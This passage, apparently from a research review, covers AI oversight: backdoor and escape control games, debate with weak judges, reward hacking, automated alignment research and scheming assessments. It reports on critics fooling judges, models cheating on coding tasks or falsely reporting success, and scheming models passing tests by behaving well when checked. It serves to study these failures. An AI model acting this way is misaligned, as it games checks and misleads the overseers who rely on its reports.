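Debate's apparent lead means little, because guessing makes a judge right half the time but almost never wins the other games. More encouragingly, on three of four question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In the code game, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

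The code game also shows that even when work can be checked, accurate tests can miss the most important fact about it. A successful backdoor passed all the program's original tests because none of them used the input that triggered it.

In the researchers' model, skill at a game stays flat until general ability passes a threshold, then rises, and eventually levels off. A generally capable overseer could still be below the threshold in a data-poor domain. If the system were above it, a general gap of 400 points might correspond to 800 points in that domain, and the overseer's chance of winning a single contest would fall from 9% to 1%. If the system were also below the threshold, the greater danger would be a mistake that neither side recognises. Engels and colleagues did not compare domains in this way, and their games are simplified. In the wargame, for instance, another language model decides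 whether the AI has escaped.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is meant to make errors easier to spot. One model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. If false claims are harder to defend than true ones, models trained to win debates should learn to give correct answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that this training could make the judge more accurate.

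A critic can help even without training, but only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared judges who read a debate with judges who heard only from the model defending its own answer, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The score in the last column of the table gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

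| Debater | Judge | Task | Judge's success at the task itself | Change in judging score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

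In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to separate these conditions from general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

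A judge evidently does not need to be able to do the task. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, yet it judged much better with a critic's help, because the critic could point to a specific inconsistency in a grid. A critic of expert prose can sometimes do the same by quoting a source that contradicts a claim. In a dispute over how competitors will behave in ten years, a critic has few such facts to cite, so the judge may have to choose the forecast that sounds better.

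A judge's mistakes matter more during training, because the model learns from every mistake in its favour. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no access to the reference answers. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

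In the debate version, the same model also learned to play the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without a critic, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

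Kenton and colleagues report that this recovers 45% of the gap, measured from the model trained without a critic. Burns and colleagues measured the gap from the supervisor's own score. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, so by that definition the share recovered would be about 76% with debate and 56% without. The stability matters more than the two-point gain. In a domain without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method that has to be stopped at the right moment would be of little use.

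The critic could also fool the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every debate. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiment, that critics under the limit still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution had a catastrophic flaw. They are willing to accept a dishonest critic because developers would keep only the solver's first answer, but they regard the tricks as a problem to fix.

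*RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* describes a more extreme case, in which solutions to mathematics problems became more accurate during training while the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected more and more of the correct ones. In one version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The published curves come from a single run, but the two trends can occur together. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Training with such a judge can improve a system, but anyone who relied on its individual verdicts would discard 80% of the correct answers.

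Adding more criticism may be an easy way to make judges more reliable. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* selects the best of many attempts instead of training, and finds that extra rounds of debate help protect the judge from being fooled. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that an additional round could make up for a weaker judge, although rebuttals made no measurable difference in the untrained debates that Elasky and colleagues studied. In a follow-up to the best-of-many experiments, Pfau, a researcher at the alignment organisation Resolution, found that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a great deal, while searching for the single most damaging critique helped very little, except in one programming setting. However, averaging removes only mistakes that differ between critiques, and in a data-poor domain, critics based on the same model may all lack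 the same knowledge.

### People checking work outside their expertise

An AI judge is only a substitute for a human one. Early experiments with people simulated a lack of knowledge by having judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of this research, short debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later experiment, debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. Elasky and colleagues report that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so some of the benefit probably comes from access to evidence rather than better checking.

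Not having read a document is a mild form of ignorance, because a single quotation can settle an argument about a story. A client who lacks a lawyer's sense of which precedents matter cannot get it from a quotation. The laboratory trial with novices came closer to testing this lack of expertise, since many participants acted on bad advice from the models. An experienced biologist would probably have caught at least some of those mistakes before starting work.

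Leike (2023), in the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model. This held whether the summary came from an AI, from a person, or from a person who had deliberately added a subtle error. Leike called the effect fairly modest. Elasky and colleagues cite similar results for code, but note that the critiques sometimes describe problems that don't exist.

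Because AI critiques can invent problems, a higher detection rate is not enough to show that they help reviewers. Suppose reviewers working alone flag 40% of flawed reports and 10% of sound ones, and with AI critiques they flag 70% and 40%. They catch more flawed reports, but the difference between the two rates is still 30 points. The critiques have made them more suspicious but no better at telling flawed reports from sound ones.

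Leike argues that a good test of oversight needs tasks that are realistic, too hard for people to judge unaided, and have known answers. These requirements conflict, because realistic tasks that people cannot judge unaided seldom have known answers. One workaround is "sandwiching", in which non-experts with AI help try to match experts' judgements. It could work for expert prose, but it requires experts whom the researchers trust, and experts often disagree about long-range strategy.

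Leike's preferred method is to plant flaws. Researchers take a real answer, introduce a known error, and randomly show reviewers either the original or the altered version, with or without AI help. Because the researchers do not need to know whether the original was perfect, the method is one of the few that could work in data-poor domains. A fluent speaker could plant a mistranslation in a Quechua text, for example, and a business analyst could add a false assumption to a strategy. But the test covers only errors that someone thought to plant, and those may be easier to find than natural ones. An AI assistant might also recognise the style of a planted error without understanding the subject.

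The weak-to-strong and debate experiments avoid the conflict by using tasks with known answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton chose mathematics for that reason. For fuzzy tasks, they suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for ground truth. This is reasonable where the powerful judge knows the subject well, but in a data-poor domain it may have the same gaps as the smaller judge, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

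### Whether gaps keep people in control

Morris and colleagues give two opposing accounts of how uneven ability affects safety. A highly uneven system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complex plan across many domains. It would then need people to fill its gaps, and they would have opportunities to intervene. However, a system could also have superhuman skill in one area without the common sense to use it safely, and might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem". They present both accounts as possibilities for researchers to test. The paper gives their own opinion, not Google DeepMind's official policy.

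Both accounts can be true of the same system, because they concern different risks. A long plan fails if any necessary step fails. If a system has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and a 10% chance at the fifth, the plan succeeds about 7% of the time. But an accident may need only one bad decision, so the weakness that stops the plan could also cause the accident.

The protection also disappears if a person or another model can do the fifth step. If they have a 90% chance of success, the plan succeeds 59% of the time. That person might be an accomplice or might have no idea what the plan is for, so a system can depend on people without any of them overseeing it.

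The hopeful account fits formal proofs best. A system that proves theorems still needs someone to decide which theorems are worth proving, and a person can usually check a theorem's statement far more easily than its proof. Poor judgement does limited harm because the proof checker rejects false proofs. With rare programming languages, the dependence on people may not last. GPT-5.4 got around its weakness in Brainfuck by using Python, without human help. When a program can check the work, developers can also train a model directly on its weaknesses.

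Persuasive expert prose fits the Golem Problem better. The system writes so well that the reader sees no reason to consult a specialist and, without expertise, cannot tell where the judgement behind the prose is poor. Debate may help if a critic can point to something the reader can verify.

A system would most plausibly continue to need people for long-range strategy, where they also have the least leverage. A board of directors gains little from keeping the final decision if it cannot tell the system's good plans from its bad ones. Much AI safety research has the same difficulty. Researchers could test whether uneven ability makes systems safer by keeping them dependent on people. They could compare systems with similar average ability but different amounts of unevenness, and record how often each one needs human help and how often the helpers catch a planted error. More requests for help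 from the more uneven system would confirm that it depends on people, but this dependence would make it safer only if the helpers also caught most of the errors.

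## Arguments about automating safety research

AI companies hope to use AI to make AI safe. Much of this work is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. If AI speeds up capability research much sooner than alignment research, companies could build very powerful systems before anyone knows how to keep them safe.

Capability researchers get plenty of measurable feedback by training a model, running a benchmark and seeing whether the score rose. Alignment researchers have benchmarks too, but none measures how a powerful model will behave once it could do serious harm. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note to colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, points out that the two kinds of research have no common unit of speed. What matters is whether people solve alignment for a given level of capability before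 models reach it.

### Safety work with and without a score

Some safety research is as easy to measure as capability research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people judge it.

| How people judge the work | Example in capability research | Example in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| A number goes up or down | Predicting text more accurately | Making a model flatter users less often |
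| Experiments or proofs | Explaining why a training method works | Testing whether a model fakes good behaviour during training |
| Thinking and arguing | Planning how to build general AI | Deciding whether all the evidence shows that a new model is safe |

People have a good record of judging experiments and proofs, but a much weaker one in philosophy, politics and predictions about the distant future, where they argue for decades without settling much. Carlsmith calls this harder-to-judge work "conceptual research" and worries most about automating it.

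*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) classifies benchmark design as conceptual work, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. Agents could run every experiment and still depend on someone to decide what the score should measure. If the best available score is poor, optimising for it could produce a less aligned model than following the researchers' best guess about how to train an aligned one.

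### Claude agents as alignment researchers

In an April 2026 Anthropic experiment by Wen and colleagues, Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers at training a strong model on a weak model's labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the problem the team chose was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success.

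The methods the agents developed for chat preferences transferred only partly to mathematics and code. The best one recovered 94% of the performance gap in mathematics and 47% in code, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The next best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the model worse at code. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear gain. It used a method that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original setting. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report lists better ones. Wen and colleagues suspect the trial showed no clear gain because they failed to draw a strong enough signal out of Sonnet 4.

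The agents also found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent learned that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the weak model's labels. Some of these shortcuts still worked on test questions designed to differ from the training questions. A held-out test can therefore miss a shortcut if the test has the same flaw as the training questions.

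A larger experiment followed in August, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten problems, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and shared their results.

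A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of n scores. A method that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero, so agents could not succeed by ignoring a benchmark.

These results transferred better. For all ten problems, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered.

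Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced safety researchers. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people worked on. However, the 28 researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it.

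In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the comparison may overstate the quality of its work.

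Agents can evidently do useful safety research when people supply good tests. But Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. In 30 days, one machine can run 1,440 half-hour experiments one after another, but only ten three-day ones. If alignment research needs more of the long experiments, alignment could improve more slowly than capability even if every result were measurable.

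### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are concerned with the work that has no such tests. They assume that no agent is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective, and argue that automated research could still make people wrongly confident in a dangerous model. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Automated alignment research has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming. The estimate must be accurate as well as reassuring.
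2. The assessment depends on judgements that people make badly and cannot easily check, such as what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger one.
3. Agents that learn from human approval will make mistakes in these judgements, and human reviewers will miss many of them.
4. The mistakes will be harder to find than those of human researchers.
5. Developers cannot count on experience to correct the mistakes, because an assessment that is too optimistic could lead them to release a dangerous model.

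To support the second premise, Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments eventually forced physicists to abandon the idea. Fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, correct their mistakes less reliably.

The fourth premise rests partly on how training affects errors. Suppose a set of research papers contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Developers then train the agents on the reviewers' corrections, which removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones.

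| | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 |
| After training | 9.5 | 45.5 |

Reviewers now find about a fifth as many errors, which looks like great progress, but almost as many errors as before get past them.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who knows only human mistakes might not think to look for this. Agents can produce far more papers than people have time to read carefully, and a solution for a superintelligent system might depend on ideas that no person can follow.

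The evidence for these premises is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that agents can produce misleading work, but they are weak evidence that such work gets past reviewers, because the testers caught it. Nobody has yet compared how many errors reviewers miss in agents' safety research with how many they miss in people's. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

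This argument depends mainly on the lack of ground truth. More examples of research that reviewers approved would not help, because those examples would contain the errors that reviewers miss. More data could help with the unfamiliar mistakes, though. Reviewers have seen few of them so far, and could learn to recognise the common kinds from a good catalogue.

### Correlated evidence

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is false, they could all be misleading.

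A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose scheming and not scheming start out equally likely. A model that is not scheming passes every test, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. There is also a probability w that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes them all. The chance that a scheming model passes n tests is then

s = (1 − w) × (1/2)ⁿ + w

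and the probability that a model which passed all n tests is scheming is s / (1 + s). The table compares an assessor who treats the tests as independent, so that w is zero, with one who allows a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong.

| Tests passed | Treated as independent | 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
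| 100 | Almost zero | 9.1% |

After ten tests, the assessor who ignores the shared theory underestimates the probability of scheming by a factor of about 90. Another 90 tests of the same kind would barely change the true probability, but research that cut the chance of the theory being wrong from 10% to 1% would reduce the probability after ten tests to about 1.1%. The assessor therefore needs an independent check on the theory more than additional tests.

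Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share parameters and training. In the August experiment, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. The agents still scored highly, and giving them different human ideas to start from did not raise their scores. Variety may matter more for gathering independent evidence than for getting the best result on a benchmark.

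Some of these links are easy to find, for example when two papers use the same tool to look inside a model. Others do not show up when assessors compare papers two at a time, because any two of three results can be unrelated to each other and still together determine the third. An agent could pick out a few key papers to shrink the problem, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues think debate and similar oversight methods do not yet solve this problem, because they break a question into parts without a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

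### Claims that are dangerous to test

Griffin argues that alignment may lag because its most informative tests are also the most dangerous. Medicine has a mild form of the same problem. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but possibly too late for those patients. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect in people.

Capability researchers can often get feedback that is fairly direct and safe. A company can test a model's productivity by giving it real work, and a failure mostly costs money or leads to legal trouble. Even on a vague task, such as writing a good statement of company culture, the quality of the work may eventually affect profits. Griffin claims only that measuring models' capability is usually safe, not that building more capable models is safe.

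Giving a superintelligent system the chance to seize power is not a safe way to test whether it would. The safer substitutes are simulations, tests on weaker models, and expert judgments of whether the research looks convincing. An agent that optimises to convince experts may get better at persuasion without getting better at alignment.

The argument is strong for claims about what a system will do when nobody can stop it. It is weaker for much everyday safety work, since a company can learn from ordinary use whether a model flatters people or invents facts, and a single mistake rarely causes a catastrophe. Researchers can also build partial substitutes for the dangerous test, for example by training a small model to hide a goal and checking whether their detection methods find it. This gives solid evidence about the small model, but someone still has to judge whether the methods will work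 on a much more capable one.

The problem Griffin describes is a lack of observations of the dangerous event itself, which more text would not provide. Griffin regards infrequent feedback as a separate difficulty that affects capability and alignment research about equally. Alignment may keep up if alignment researchers can find tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback, but whether they can is the main uncertainty.

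### Judging the work and the process behind it

When people cannot fully check a piece of research, they can still consider how it was produced. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A physicist can judge its claims by reading it, while a layperson can look at the authors' reputation and how carefully other experts reviewed the book. Most judgements draw on both the content and how it was produced. A detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, but the same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence.

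Researchers usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do honest work. They know less about what an AI is trying to do, so they have to examine its work more closely or find other evidence about how it was produced. They can train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will do well on even harder problems that people can't check. However, a scheming model could defeat this test by behaving well wherever it expects people to check. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of deception.

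Carlsmith gives several reasons for hope about automating safety research. An AI that matches the best human researchers would already help a great deal, and its work should be much easier to check than a superintelligence's. Businesses also want to automate biology, product design and other work that is hard to judge, so they will invest in solving many of the same problems. Agents can also run alignment experiments at computer speed, often with less computing power than capability experiments need.

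The most important of Carlsmith's proposals is to automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialities, who cannot judge string theory themselves, would then try to reach those results with the model's help. If a method of oversight let them succeed, that would be evidence that it works on problems its users cannot judge unaided.

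This approach creates ground truth by hiding answers that experts already have. It works less well for the conceptual questions that worry Carlsmith most, because experts rarely agree on the answers. Success in physics would also have to carry over to judgements about AI safety.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that people can build human-level AI researchers without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that even routine experiments require judgement, because an agent searching for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to interpret them and how to present the results. If such small choices often change the conclusions, automating experiments first is riskier than it looks. Carlsmith also concedes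 that commercial solutions for fields such as biology might come too late, or depend on more dangerous systems.

### Whether checking research is easier than doing it

In the 2023 talk on supervising hard tasks, Leike argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. A programmer who might never find a bug in a large program can usually confirm it when shown the faulty line and an input that triggers it. Spectators can see who won a match without being able to play well. If alignment research is similar, people with AI assistants could supervise AI that is better at the research than they are.

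Checking work is not always easier than doing it. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and Leike doubted that people have a good way of recognising sound economic policy. Leike also raised the objection that an AI has an incentive to write proposals that look good to people but have flaws they cannot find. Leike replied that if checking alignment research were as hard as doing it, anyone with a good idea would struggle to convince others, and human researchers would be stuck as well.

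That reply shows that researchers must be able to recognise some good ideas, but not that they can recognise every bad one. Physicists who believed in the aether communicated well and were still wrong. It is also easier to confirm that a flaw is real than to confirm that a proposal has none. Suppose half of all proposals have a serious flaw, and critics find 80% of those flaws and never raise a false alarm. A proposal that passes still has a one in six chance of being seriously flawed. That may be acceptable for an idea that researchers will test, but not for the final decision to release a dangerous system.

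Anthropic's first experiment supports Leike's argument for tasks that have a score. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect checking to become harder if developers reward only results, because agents might then find methods that work but that nobody understands.

Leike's case therefore depends on a limited form of ground truth, in which people can recognise a flaw when someone shows it to them, even if they don't know the right answer. They can do this for a wrong line of code, but perhaps not for a poor judgement about how much weight to give an experiment, because experts can read the same criticism and still disagree.

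### What AIs would need before people deferred to them

At some point, people may be too slow to check most of the work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses what would have to be true before people let AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside threats, and choosing a strategy.

The AIs would have to be free of scheming, apply their full ability to vague, open-ended problems whose answers nobody can check, and show good judgement where feedback is poor or absent. They would have to keep meeting these conditions through the equivalent of years or decades of human work. As a rough target, Redwood Research suggests the ability and judgement of the best human safety researchers.

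AIs that automate safety research would not have to be perfectly aligned, because part of their job would be to make the next generation more trustworthy. Whether this works depends on where the process starts. Over ten generations, the error would fall to about a tenth of its original size if each generation reduced it by 20%, but would grow about sixfold if each increased it by 20%. Redwood Research thinks that AIs with a good enough start would probably manage the risks, and puts the chance above 90% with a small or moderate lead over other threats, such as one month. That estimate assumes the good start, which is the hardest part to verify.

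Redwood Research recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Developers would first have to rule out scheming, because a scheming model could behave well during tests. They would then test the AIs' judgement and use the results to improve it. These tests cannot include the real task, which is far larger than any test and in which even one failure would be unacceptable. Redwood Research expects testing to help developers improve the AIs but not to give a high level of assurance.

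### Where scarce data matters

Redwood Research's conditions depend on scarce data as well as missing ground truth, because some of the work involves subjects with very little to learn from. AIs might have to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. That ability would itself be dangerous, since a system that had it could become far better than people by studying much more material than anyone could read. Redwood Research guesses that AIs will not need it, partly because they can make up for slower learning with more data, but that is least likely to work where data are scarce.

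Carlsmith treats scarce data as a separate obstacle from the difficulty of judging research. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback. Carlsmith offers no special remedy beyond working to find or create more data.

Automated research could supply some of the training data that data-poor domains lack. Agents record every failed attempt, and Wen and colleagues suggest using those records to train later agents. So far the records come mainly from problems where results can be scored, which are the ones where agents need the least help. Cotton-Barratt proposes collecting training data for conceptual research too, but someone would have to decide which examples are good.

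Researchers could test how much scarce data contributes to the problem by training agents on detailed records of finished safety projects. They could then ask the agents to continue other projects whose outcomes the agents have not seen, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, and to find flaws planted in safety assessments. If the agents improved at both tasks, scarce data was holding them back. If they got better at choosing experiments but not at finding flaws, more records of the same kind would probably not make their safety judgements trustworthy.
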